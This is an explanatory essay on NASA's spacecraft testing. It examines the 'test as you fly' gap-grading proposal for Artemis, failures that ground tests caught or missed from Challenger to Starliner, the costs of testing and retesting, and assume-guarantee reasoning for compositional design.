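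The station's US laboratory module also went through "day in the life" tests, in which engineers ran many of its normal activities at once. The tests overloaded and crashed the module's main computers while there was still time to correct the software. Ground tests like these cannot reproduce everything about the assembled station, because the sections are not floating in space and cables on a factory floor do not put the same forces on a module as docking does. But they let engineers find many wiring and software problems while the hardware is still easy to reach.

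### Scoring the gaps for Artemis

Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, presents a similar problem. Different companies build the Orion crew capsule, the lunar landers and the spacesuits, often in different places and to different schedules. When Gill and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, NASA planned for Orion and a lander to meet for the first time in lunar orbit on Artemis III, before two astronauts landed on the Moon. NASA changed this plan in February 2026. Artemis III is now due to practise docking with one or both commercial landers in Earth orbit, and the first landing has moved to Artemis IV. The vehicles will still meet for the first time in space, but the crew will be much closer to Earth if something goes wrong.

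Gill and colleagues propose a common process for finding and recording differences between tests and flight. For each planned test, engineers compare the test setup with the flight configuration and grade the hardware from A to D.

| Grade | What engineers connect in the test |
|---|---|
| A | Flight hardware to flight hardware |
| B | Flight hardware to a high-fidelity emulator |
| C | A high-fidelity emulator to one made from commercial parts |
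| D | Two emulators made from commercial parts |

They grade the software in a similar way. They also give two grades from A to C, one for how much of the planned operation the test includes and one for how well it reproduces physical characteristics such as signal delay and radio noise. An A means the test represents everything relevant, a B some of it, and a C none of it.

If engineers test Orion's radio with a high-fidelity emulator because the lander is unavailable, the hardware gets a B. If they rehearse a normal approach but never interrupt the signal, operations also get a B. The engineers then write an "exception" for each gap, stating whether it could affect crew safety or mission success. They also suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as a separate test of what each vehicle does when it loses contact.

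The programme's managers can accept the exception or reject it and require a better test. Either way, the decision goes into a database they can consult before launch. Gill and colleagues stress that approval means only that the programme has understood the risk and agreed to take it, and that the gap remains just as risky. They also want the process to start while engineers are still planning tests, because programmes have often accepted such gaps near the end, with little time or money left to close them.

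A searchable database should help managers notice when one vehicle's tests depend heavily on emulators, but the grades do not measure risk. A grade of B could refer to an emulator that differs trivially from the real lander or to one that lacks the fault most likely to endanger the crew. The process also usually leaves out requirements that engineers verify by analysis or inspection. These include some of the forces between docking vehicles, because it is impractical to dock fully assembled spacecraft under Earth's gravity. Managers could therefore get an incomplete picture of some of the connections that are hardest to test unless they read the database together with the assumptions behind those analyses.

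### Whether NASA has an environmental test standard

NASA has had an agency-wide standard for testing payloads since 1996. The current version includes vibration, shock, thermal and electromagnetic tests, and specifies separate load levels for crewed and robotic payloads. Gill and colleagues state that NASA has no standard for environmental testing or for test as you fly, and that each programme sets its own requirements. Taken literally, their claim about environmental testing is wrong.

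The statement is easier to defend if it refers to a single standard for everything in Artemis. NASA excludes launch vehicles from its payload standard, which it wrote for hardware that operates in Earth orbit. Projects can adapt the standard to other environments, and crewed systems may need verification that it does not cover. The standard also leaves important choices to each programme, including the number of failure-free hours. According to Gill and colleagues, NASA generally follows military guidance on test levels and durations, and Goddard is the only NASA centre whose own standard specifically covers "test as you fly".

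The payload standard requires end-to-end tests under realistic conditions, but it has no method for comparing the gaps that remain when several organisations test vehicles separately. The Artemis proposal would supply one. Each programme would still have to decide how large a gap it can accept.

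## What NASA's tests have caught and missed

Ground tests have exposed faults that could have killed NASA crews. But NASA has also lost or endangered missions whose hardware had passed its tests. In most of those cases, engineers had tested the part that failed, though under conditions or in an order that did not match the flight.

### Faults found on the ground

The space shuttle's main engines were a new design, and every launch needed three of them to run together for more than eight minutes. Engineers began by testing single engines. According to Gill and colleagues, the first 150 firings averaged only about 23 seconds and exposed serious problems, especially in the high-pressure fuel pump. By the end of development, engineers had done 394 firings and were running the engine at full power for 520 seconds, the length of a real launch.

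NASA also built the main propulsion test article, which had three engines in a flight-weight copy of the shuttle's tail, fed by a flight-like external tank. Engineers tested it 18 times before the first launch in 1981, and the tests exposed at least four significant failures. The engineers redesigned parts whose failure could have been catastrophic and tightened their checks on the nozzle's brazed joints, on welding material, and on the alignment of the small tubes that inject liquid oxygen. Any of these flaws could have destroyed the first shuttle and killed its crew.

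Most of these corrections concern how individual engines were made rather than how three engines affect one another. In principle, a single-engine test might have found the same flaws. NASA ran 575 such tests before the first launch, but the larger test still found faults that they had missed. A test at a higher level of assembly can therefore recheck the parts as well as test their interactions for the first time.

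The "day in the life" tests crashed the main computers of the space station's laboratory module when some of the computers' tasks ran past their allotted time. The tests also exposed a mistake in an earlier laboratory test of the software, which had inaccurately simulated messages from the module's other equipment. More tests in that laboratory would have repeated the error. The developers reworked and retested the software before the module flew in 2001.

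For Artemis I, the first flight of NASA's current Moon rocket, the teams responsible for the rocket, the Orion capsule and the launch site each had a high-fidelity test laboratory. Many problems still appeared only when engineers brought the real hardware together at Kennedy Space Center.

### The shuttle engine's record

By the last test in 2009, NASA had fired shuttle engines on the ground 2,307 times, for a total of 228 hours. Gill and colleagues say the result was a "realized reliability of 1", which, taken literally, means that no engine ever failed in flight.

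The shuttles flew 135 times with three engines each, or 405 engine-flights. By the 3/T rule, 405 engine-flights without a failure would support a 95% upper limit of about one failure in 135 engine-flights, or one in 45 launches. This calculation treats all the engines as one design, but NASA upgraded them through six configurations. If the flights had been divided evenly, each configuration would have had about 68 engine-flights, enough to support a limit of only about one failure in 23 engine-flights.

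On 29 July 1985, nearly six minutes into mission STS-51-F, Challenger's centre engine shut down because both sensors measuring the temperature in its fuel pump had failed. When a sensor on another engine also began to fail, a flight controller told the crew to disable the automatic shutdown. Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, in the shuttle programme's only "abort to orbit". Counting this shutdown as one failure in 405 engine-flights raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to about one in 85.

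A count of engine failures could reasonably exclude this one because the engine was mechanically sound, or include it because the engine's own sensors shut it down and the crew lost that engine's thrust. "Realized reliability" is therefore meaningful only with a definition of failure. Even a perfect record on past flights is not an estimate of the risk on the next one.

On the shuttle mission STS-93, in July 1999, a pin shot out of an oxygen-injection tube in one of Columbia's engines and damaged the nozzle. Technicians had plugged two of the tubes with pins and had not test-fired the engine afterwards, because they regarded the repair as standard. In earlier ground tests, 19 pins had come out, 18 of them during the first firing, so a single test would very probably have exposed the loose one. Gill and colleagues describe the result as an abort to orbit, but Columbia reached a slightly low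 orbit without aborting.

The engine still has a good record, probably in large part because of the testing. Test failures prompted some of the upgrades. At 520 seconds per flight, the 405 engine-flights add up to about 58 hours, so NASA ran the engines on the ground for almost four times as long as in flight.

### Conditions the tests did not match

On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right solid rocket booster. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint when pressure inside the booster forced it slightly open. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so the rings could not close the gap in time.

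The booster motor had passed seven full-scale firings before the first shuttle flight. But the lowest temperature at any previous launch had been 53°F (12°C), and on the morning of the Challenger accident, NASA measured 25°F (−4°C) on the left booster and 8°F (−13°C) on the right. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, concluded that the tests had not covered the full range of operating conditions. Engineers had also fired the motors horizontally, although the shuttle launches upright.

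A much smaller test had already shown the danger. The commission's 1986 report describes how Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compressed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F, and managers overruled them. NASA's launch rules set a minimum air temperature but no minimum for the joints.

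The ground tests of the Orion capsule's heat shield were too severe in one respect. When Orion returned from the uncrewed Artemis I mission in December 2022, engineers found that charred material had broken away from the shield in more than 100 places. The shield's coating, Avcoat, is supposed to char and wear away gradually. NASA explained in December 2024 that gas had built up inside the coating and cracked it.

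The damage occurred because Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. Between the two periods of strong heating, char formed more slowly, but the heat already in the coating kept producing gas. In the ground tests, engineers had heated samples faster than the flight did, which formed a porous char that let the gas escape.

Qualification tests rely on the idea that hardware that survives harsher conditions will also survive milder ones. That is usually true of a load on a metal bracket, but it was false for Avcoat, the heat shield material, because the outcome depended on how fast gas formed relative to porous char. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, so a crew would have been safe. NASA decided to keep the same heat shield design for Artemis II and shorten the re-entry path.

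### Sequences the tests interrupted

Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December 1999 during its descent to Mars. It sent no data on the way down, so the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could identify only the most probable cause in its March 2000 report.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, so that the computer could shut down the engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown and stored the result. It was supposed to start acting on the sensors once the lander had descended to about 40 metres, but at that height it would have read the stored result and shut down the engines immediately. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

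Engineers knew about the false signals, and a system requirement told the programmers not to use the sensor data too early. But it did not explain why, and the programmers did not realise they had to discard earlier readings. NASA's Mars Program Independent Assessment Team found that a system test could have caught the mistake, but the sensors were wrongly wired, so the false signals never reached the computer. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test with the legs unfolding.

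Boeing's Starliner, a capsule designed to carry astronauts to the space station, had its first uncrewed flight in December 2019. Before launch, it took the wrong time from its rocket and set its clock about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, it behaved as though it were at a later stage of the mission, used too much propellant and could not reach the station.

Boeing had tested the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking in chunks rather than in one continuous run. The chunk that included the launch ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the clock error would have had a visible effect. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, acknowledged in 2020 that continuing the test to the next engine burn would have shown the capsule missing that burn.

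NASA reported that the joint review team investigated two software coding errors and a loss of communication with the ground. The second coding error could have made the service module, which holds most of the thrusters, bump into the crew capsule after the two separated. Engineers found this error while the capsule was still in orbit and corrected it before the return.

### A bearing without a life test

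The space station has two large rotary joints that turn its solar panels to follow the Sun. In late 2007, one became so hard to turn that its motor drew more current than was safe, and operators had to shut the joint down. Its designers had relied partly on thin gold films to lubricate surfaces exposed to space. Gill and colleagues blame a vulnerable design together with lubrication problems. Astronauts replaced worn parts and applied grease.

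The joint was supposed to last 30 years, but the programme had neither the time nor the money for a life test, and engineers had no widely accepted way to speed one up. A full test would have taken very long because the joint turns once per orbit, or about 170,000 times in 30 years. But the damaged joint had started work only in June 2007, so it ran into trouble after roughly 1% of those turns. A test lasting a few months in a vacuum chamber could have exposed the problem.

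A test might also have missed the problem. The similar joint on the other side of the station had been turning for longer and had no comparable damage. A single test copy that behaved like that one would have passed.

### Starliner's crewed flight in 2024

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner's first crewed flight on 5 June 2024. As they approached the space station, software switched off five thrusters because their combustion chamber pressure was outside its limits. The capsule could no longer dock, according to NASA's February 2026 investigation report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the crew reached the station. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule 286 days after launch.

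Heat appears to have caused the thruster failures in two ways. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that some of the oxidizer, the liquid that burns the fuel, boiled before it reached the combustion chamber, and that Teflon seals in the valves swelled and bulged into the flow. The investigation report, as excerpted by SpaceQ (2026), lists both of these and the demands that the guidance software placed on the thrusters as the "most probable" direct causes. When NASA released the report, it said that work on the technical root cause was continuing.

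The thrusters' qualification tests had not covered the heat of a real mission. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, and some thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. According to the passages in The Space Review, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". The report lists as a root cause Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, which allowed the thrusters to operate outside their qualified range.

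According to an unsigned summary of the report by New Space Economy, engineers cooled the thrusters between test runs to save time, and the tests left out heat from the larger engines nearby. If so, the tests lacked much of the heat that caused the trouble in flight.

Even after the failure, engineers found it hard to reproduce the conditions on the ground. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) describes firing a new thruster in more than 1,000 pulses to simulate the trip to the station, then simulating the journey home five times. The team then added longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the heat of the flight. Steve Stich, NASA's commercial crew programme manager, told SpaceNews that the tests had still not reached the temperatures engineers wanted. The housings around the thrusters, known as "doghouses", may have retained more heat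 than expected. A test of a thruster alone would miss that effect unless engineers already knew how much heat to add.

Gill and colleagues instead write that a helium leak reduced the pressure in the propellant tanks and thus the thrust. They also call the mission OFT-2, which was the uncrewed flight in 2022. The investigation report treats the helium leaks as a separate problem. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked, most probably because oxidizer had degraded seals that were also the wrong size.

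The report describes two further problems. One of the capsule's own thrusters failed during the empty return, probably because of corrosion, and losing another that fired in the same direction would have killed a crew. NASA also required the propulsion system to tolerate two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit, but it could not. This flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch. A systematic analysis of the design could have revealed the flaw, which would never have shown up in tests with everything working.

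NASA had limited knowledge of the hardware partly because it bought the flights as a service from Boeing, which owned Starliner. The investigation report names NASA's "hands-off" approach early in the programme as another root cause, because it left the agency without enough information to judge the spacecraft. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the NASA inspector general's summary of its June 2026 audit, adds that NASA had limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight simulator training data and did not use them, so it did not fully analyse failures in the simulations. The summary does not say the same about thruster test data, so the audit supports a general criticism of NASA's oversight but does not show that NASA declined to look at evidence about the thrusters.

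According to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, the audit lists helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute problems as the three longstanding obstacles to certifying Starliner for crews. NASA announced in November 2025 that the next flight would carry only cargo. In September 2026, Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* gave the flight's date as December or January, and by late October Emily B reported January 2027. A crewed flight could follow in mid-2028. The upgrades and new rocket certifications add $359 million to NASA's costs, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

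Boeing is adding thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, along with software that fires the thrusters less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F (56°C). Boeing is also redesigning the valve part that holds the Teflon seals, but that work is due to finish only in time for the crewed flight, so the redesigned part would apparently first fly with astronauts on board. Confidence in it would depend on ground tests that reproduce the heat better than the earlier ones did.

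### What would have caught each fault

An explicit interface contract would have been an alternative to some of these tests. Such a contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The table compares this option with running more tests of the same kind and with making the tests more like the flight. The table's answers are judgments made in hindsight.

| Fault | More tests of the same kind | Better-matched tests | Explicit interface contract |
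|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's booster joint | No | Yes, by firing a cold motor | Yes, with an enforced minimum joint temperature |
| Orion's heat shield | No | Yes, with slower and interrupted heating | Possibly, with a minimum heating rate |
| Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors | Yes, by repeating the test after the rewiring | Yes, by the same test | Yes, with a warning about false signals |
| Starliner's clock in 2019 | No | Yes, by one continuous run | Probably, with a rule for when the rocket's time is valid |
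| Space station's solar array joint | No | Probably, by a life test in vacuum | No |
| Starliner's thrusters in 2024 | No | Probably, with heat from the neighbouring hardware | Only if NASA had enforced the temperature limit |

Repeating the same tests would have helped least. The original Orion heating tests would not have revealed how the coating behaved when it heated up more slowly, however often they were repeated. Mars Polar Lander is an exception, because engineers had already designed the right test and needed to run it again. The repair on STS-93 was a similar case.

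Better-matched tests do well in the table partly because investigators now know which conditions to match. Before Artemis I, a cautious engineer would probably have asked for more heat rather than less. For the station's joint, someone would have had to decide how many copies to test and for how long.

Contracts would have been most useful where one group knew something that another group needed. The Mars Polar Lander is the clearest example. If the requirement had included the fact that unfolding the legs could trigger the sensors, a programmer could have cleared the stored readings with a very small code change. A contract would have helped little with the solar array joint, because nobody knew that the lubrication would fail.

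A written limit is also not enough if managers can set it aside. Thiokol's engineers proposed a temperature limit the night before Challenger's launch, and Starliner's thrusters already had qualification limits. Managers went ahead with both flights despite evidence that conditions might be outside the tested range. A contract could at least have made clear that the earlier test results no longer applied, but someone would still have needed the authority to stop the flight.

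### Mishaps as a biased sample

These cases cannot show how often NASA's tests fail to catch serious faults. A lost spacecraft leads to a public investigation, but a bad solder joint found on a vibration table is usually repaired and recorded internally. Gill and colleagues also chose their examples to argue for testing hardware as it will fly, so they had little reason to include expensive tests that found nothing.

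Hindsight adds another bias. If a project has 200 known differences between its tests and the flight, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious failure, the chance that at least one will cause such a failure is about 18%. After a failure, investigators can identify the difference responsible and recommend the test that would have caught it. That test then looks like an obvious omission, although beforehand it was no more promising than tests for the other 199 differences.

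Even the official list of mishaps depends on administrative decisions. NASA took 21 months to classify Starliner's crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators had recommended that classification partly so that the flight would appear in the agency's mishap databases. Anyone who searched those databases in 2025 for serious mishaps would have missed this test failure.

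A fairer measure would count every serious fault on a set of missions, including successful ones, and record which test or flight first exposed it. The 329 error reports that Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed at Goddard come closer to this than a list of accidents does. But they cover only one data system during its development and integration testing, so they cannot show how many faults would have remained once it was in use.

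## What testing at every stage costs

A flight computer's vibration test takes only three minutes, but most of its cost comes from the equipment and work needed before and after. Somebody has to own a shaker, engineers have to prepare the test and study the results, and other work on the computer stops in the meantime. The shaking also wears the hardware slightly, and any repair or later change may mean another test.

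Project managers can budget fairly well for equipment and planned staff time, but delays, late repairs and repeated tests are much harder to predict. These caused most of the problems on the James Webb Space Telescope, NASA's best-documented case.

### Equipment, staff and time

Test hardware alone can be a large expense. Before the first shuttle launch, engineers tested 21 main engines for a total of more than 87,000 seconds, according to Gill and colleagues, and only three of those engines flew on that mission. Large test chambers are also scarce, especially ones that can combine conditions such as heat and vibration.

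Some tests take years no matter how much money is available. NASA is developing high-powered electric thrusters that need a life test of three and a half years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports in its latest annual review of NASA's major projects, *NASA* (2026), that the test started late. The project expected to finish after its current target of January 2029, although a change of mission may reduce the hours the thrusters have to run.

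The same review found that the 18 major projects in development had accumulated about $4.7 billion in cost overruns and 14 years of delay. The Orion capsule accounted for almost three quarters of the overruns. These totals cover design and construction as well as testing, so they do not show what testing costs. They are more useful for estimating the cost of a delay, during which a project has to keep paying its specialists even if its spacecraft is idle. A seven-month slip in Orion's launch added $261 million, or about $37 million a month. The radar satellite NISAR, a much smaller project, reported an $11 million overrun, or under $4 million a month, that officials attributed to a three-month launch delay while it waited for the results of an investigation into another mission's launch failure.

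Lost time matters more during the final tests. Early on, one team can test a battery while another builds an antenna. Once the spacecraft is complete, most tasks have to happen one after another, so a problem with one part can hold up everybody.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb, which launched in December 2021, has a 6.5-metre mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court, both of which had to unfold in space. The assembled telescope was too large for engineers to practise the unfolding in a vacuum chamber, so they tested smaller parts under space conditions, unfolded the larger assemblies in ordinary air and relied on analysis for the rest. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) describes five rounds of integration and testing, which by then had taken about ten years.

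The schedule began to slip in 2017. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2018) found that the project had used up all its spare time on technical problems, including one found in a vibration test. For several years, the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, had also planned to reduce its workforce but kept finding that it still needed the people.

NASA then appointed an independent board under Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive. The board's report, which NASA (2018) released with its responses, concluded that on Webb a very small mistake could cost months and tens of millions of dollars. It gave three examples:

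- Someone cleaned valves in the propulsion system with a solvent without asking the valves' supplier whether it was safe. Engineers had to remove the valves, repair or replace them, and put them back.
- A technician wired a test incorrectly and sent too much voltage through some pressure sensors. The inspector had taken the technician's word that the wiring was right.
- Workers tightened the lock nuts on the sunshield's covers only until they were flush with the ends of their bolts, so that the bolts would not snag the delicate membrane. The nuts could not lock properly in that position, and after an acoustic test technicians found loose hardware inside the spacecraft.

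Young said that the loose fasteners alone added about six months, The Space Review reported. At the project's average spending of $34.7 million a month, that delay would cost about $208 million. When the board included the fastener problem in its own schedule analysis, the launch date it considered 70% likely to be met moved from 1 August 2020 to 7 March 2021. That delay of a little over seven months would cost about $250 million.

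The board multiplied the same monthly figure by the whole 29-month delay and got about $1 billion. NASA's official estimate of the extra cost was $828 million. By 2021, Webb's total cost had reached about $9.7 billion, nearly twice the 2009 estimate, but much of that growth came from technical and management problems before the final tests.

The cost of the fasteners came from a mistake that nobody found until the spacecraft was nearly complete, not from the acoustic test. The nuts were already wrong, and the noise of the launch might well have shaken them loose if the test had not. An inspector who knew how far a bolt had to protrude could have found the mistake at almost no cost on the day the workers fitted the nuts.

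The pressure sensors are different because the test itself damaged them. Repeated folding and unfolding also wore the sunshield. In January 2021, the project used about 24 days of its spare time to repair small tears, patch the areas that wore most and make up for work lost to the pandemic. GAO does not say how many of those days were spent on the tears. More frequent tests of flight hardware find more faults but also increase the risk of damaging it.

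### How fast the cost of an error rises

Many engineers believe that an error costs more to fix the longer it stays in a system. One wrong sentence in the requirements may lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and pages of instructions, all of which somebody has to change once the error is found.

Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues tried to measure this for NASA in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004). They made three estimates for a project resembling a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. They made one by adding up costs from the bottom, another by breaking down a project's total cost, and a third by working from the top down through a hypothetical project. They set the cost of immediately fixing a requirements error at one unit.

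Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the same effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 (*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2016). Developers on these projects had logged their working time by the minute. The table compares the two sets of results for requirements errors.

| When engineers found the error | Cost relative to an immediate fix (Stecklein and colleagues) | Median time to fix (Menzies and colleagues) |
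|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12–13 minutes |
| Design | 3–8 | 9–10 minutes |
| Building or coding, including unit tests | 7–16 | 10–13 minutes |
| Integration and system test | 21–78 | 24–33 minutes |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | not measured |

In the software projects, late fixes took at most about two and a half times as long as early ones, and that difference was not statistically significant. Across errors of all origins, the only significant increase was threefold, for planning mistakes that developers found when testing single units of code.

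Nearly every source that Menzies and colleagues found for the belief led back to *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by Barry Boehm that drew on large projects of the 1970s, and the original data were no longer available. The NASA paper cites nine earlier sets of multipliers as studies of the question, but according to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's came from real data on several projects. Four were made-up examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one gave, without any data, a multiplier of 1,000 for errors found in testing.

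This is a serious criticism of the NASA paper's review of earlier work. It is less damaging to the paper's own estimates, which Menzies and colleagues count among the few based on real projects, in this case five at NASA. But those estimates are very rough. The top of the range for operation is more than fifty times the bottom, and the range overlaps with the one for integration and test, so an error found in operation might cost less to fix than one found during integration and test. The multipliers also apply only to errors in requirements, not to faults introduced during assembly, such as a loose nut.

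The 171 projects are a poor guide to spacecraft for other reasons. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, and the data stop before delivery. All the teams used a method that emphasises early reviews, developed by the employer of two of the paper's four authors. Most importantly, the study counted minutes of work, not time spent waiting. Turning Webb's nuts correctly would have taken very few minutes, but everything else that had to happen took six months, while the rest of the project waited.

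The two results are therefore compatible. A late correction can be quick and still be very expensive if people have to take a spacecraft apart to make it and then test everything again. Menzies and colleagues mention a missile defence program of a million lines in which the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to its developers, who had dealt early with the risks in its overall structure. This is a single case with unpublished data, but it suggests that the multiplier depends partly on the design.

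### Retesting after a late change

Suppose a spacecraft has 20 components, divided equally among four subsystems. Testing a component takes two days, testing a subsystem takes ten, and testing the complete spacecraft takes 30. One team runs all the tests, one at a time. Shortly before launch, engineers change one component, which exchanges data with the rest of its own subsystem and with one other subsystem.

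When a component changes, testing at every stage requires engineers to retest everything, while compositional design lets them retest only what the change can affect through the component's interfaces. In this case, they would retest the component itself and two subsystems, and spend five days checking the spacecraft functions that use them.

| Level of assembly | Retest everything | Retest what the change can reach |
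|---|---|---|
| Components | 20 × 2 = 40 days | 1 × 2 = 2 days |
| Subsystems | 4 × 10 = 40 days | 2 × 10 = 20 days |
| Complete spacecraft | 30 days | 5 days |
| Total | 110 days | 27 days |

If the project spends $100,000 a day, the selective policy saves $8.3 million. The risk is that the change might affect something the engineers thought it could not reach. If such a mistake would destroy a $500 million spacecraft, skipping the tests is worthwhile on average only if the chance that they would have prevented the loss is less than about one in 60.

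A wiring diagram alone can't justify a figure like that, because it doesn't show every route by which components can affect one another. If all 20 components share a processor and nothing limits how much of its time each can use, the change can affect all of them, and the selective policy also takes 110 days. The saving comes from a design that blocks those routes. An engineer who only assumes they are blocked will calculate the same saving but accept a risk of unknown size.

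The saving also depends on whether engineers make changes separately or together. Ten changes like this one, each tested separately, would take 1,100 days under the first policy and 270 under the second. If engineers made all ten at once, in ten components spread over all four subsystems, the first policy would take 110 days and the second 90, because the second would still require tests of ten components, all four subsystems and probably the whole spacecraft. Careful control of interfaces is therefore most valuable to projects where late changes keep coming a few at a time, as they usually do in flight software.

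### Why budgets lead to waived tests

Final testing comes at the end of the schedule, so earlier delays leave less time for it. By then, managers have often spent their spare money and time. They know what another test will cost, but can only guess whether it will find a problem.

Gill and colleagues write that any test costs less than a failure later. This is true only if the test would have prevented the failure. Suppose that a ten-day test costs $1 million and has a one-in-100 chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise destroy a $500 million spacecraft. On average the test prevents $5 million in losses, so it is worth doing if it can run alongside other work. Near the end of the project, however, other work may have to wait for it. At Webb's rate of spending, ten days of waiting would add about $11 million, and a manager who considered only money would cancel the test, even though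 the risk to the spacecraft had not changed. On a crewed mission, the manager would also have to consider the crew's safety.

Planning early also leaves more ways to close a gap. To test the radio link between two spacecraft inside a building where they cannot transmit, engineers can fit a coupler over the antenna and send the signal through a cable, but the antenna's designers may need to allow for the coupler. To check a docking connection, they need adapter cables, whose connectors can take a long time to obtain. If engineers identify these needs during design, they can order the parts, choose a better emulator, test at a lower level of assembly or build in a larger margin. If they notice the gap only a few months before launch, they may have to choose between a delay and a waiver.

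A waiver can be reasonable whether managers approve it early or late. Early on, they can compare it with the alternatives and check later whether the reasoning still holds. A late waiver may look the same on paper, but the managers who approve it know that refusing would delay the launch.

Webb's review board worried that the project would cut corners to recover lost time, and told NASA to put mission success above cost and schedule. The project later used some of its spare time for an extra vibration test. Few projects could afford to follow the same advice, but Webb was a national priority on which the government had already spent billions of dollars.

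### Costs that compositional design would not remove

Compositional design would mainly reduce the cost of retesting after a change. It should also prevent some late repairs, because suppliers would have to agree on what each component needs from the others before connecting them. Both savings depend on specifying the interfaces correctly, and the project would pay for the analysis, including any mathematical proofs, long before it saw a benefit.

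A project would still need shakers, vacuum chambers and life tests. A calculation about how components interact cannot show whether a particular solder joint is sound or how long a thruster will last. Gill and colleagues note that engineers still cannot predict the effects of mechanical shock well, so they have to test for them. Operators would still need to rehearse, and engineers to run the complete system.

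Compositional design would not by itself have prevented Webb's expensive mistakes. A written contract for the valves could have listed the safe solvents, and one for the lock nuts could have stated how far the bolts had to protrude, but these would have helped only if the people doing the work had read and followed them. The technician who miswired the pressure sensors had misread a written procedure, and the inspector responsible for catching the error did not check the wiring.

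## How compositional design works

In the 20-component spacecraft example, selective retesting saved 83 days only because the design limited how a change could spread. Such a design needs a written statement of what each component requires from the others and what it provides, along with sound rules for combining those statements. It also needs an architecture that blocks any effect between components that the statements don't cover.

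### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A navigation program may be accurate only if the autopilot flies smoothly, and the autopilot may fly smoothly only if the navigation program is accurate. An engineer who wants to check either program separately has to assume something about the other. Computer scientists developed a method for this in the early 1980s, called assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form, it works like this:

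- Component A guarantees property P if property Q holds.
- Component B guarantees property Q if property P holds.
- Therefore, A and B running together guarantee both P and Q.

This argument is attractive because nobody has to analyse the two components together. But it is circular, and its conclusion is sometimes false. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses one pair of tiny programs to show a case where the conclusion is true and a case where it is false. One program repeatedly copies the variable d into the variable c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0.

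Let P be "c is always 0" and Q be "d is always 0". Each program guarantees its own property as long as the other's holds, and the conclusion that both properties hold is true, because both variables stay at 0 forever. Now let P be "c eventually becomes 1" and Q be "d eventually becomes 1". The two programs still satisfy the premises, since each will copy a 1 if the other produces one. But neither ever produces a 1, so the conclusion is false.

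The difference is that "always 0" can only fail at a particular moment. If either variable ever changed, one program would have to change its variable first. The other variable would still be 0 at that moment, so the program would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which the premises rule out. Computer scientists call a property that can only fail at a particular moment a safety property, even if it has nothing to do with danger. "Eventually 1" is not a safety property, because the programs can wait for each other forever without either taking a wrong step at any particular moment.

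For safety properties, engineers can turn the circular argument into a proof by induction over time. Suppose two controllers must each keep a valve setting between 0 and 100. Engineers check that both settings start in range. They then show that if both have been in range through step t, controller A keeps its own setting in range at step t + 1. They show the same for controller B, without looking inside A. Both settings therefore stay in range at every step.

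A guarantee of the form "if Q always holds, then P always holds" is too weak, because it allows A to break P today as long as B breaks Q tomorrow. Abadi and Lamport therefore require each guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, show that lasting just as long is enough if the components act one at a time and each guarantee restricts only its own component. Without the second condition, P and Q could both be "the cabin pressure stays below the limit". Each component would then promise to keep the pressure below the limit only for as long as it stayed there, so even a component that exceeded the limit immediately would keep its promise.

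Engineers can also prove some promises that a component will eventually act, if every wait leads back to something earlier. In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, McMillan considers a processor whose execution units sometimes need one another's results. The instruction that produces a result always enters the processor at least one step before the instruction that uses it, so a proof that an instruction finishes can assume that earlier ones did. McMillan's rule permits circular arguments if every circle contains at least one such step back in time.

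Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used the PVS tool to prove that the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. However, some correct systems cannot be verified with it. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, found the same limitation in several circular rules and devised one without it. If engineers cannot complete a proof using a rule with this limitation, the cause may be the rule rather than a flaw in the design.

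### Contracts

A contract applies this reasoning to a single component. It resembles a datasheet, which lists the output guaranteed for a given range of input voltages.

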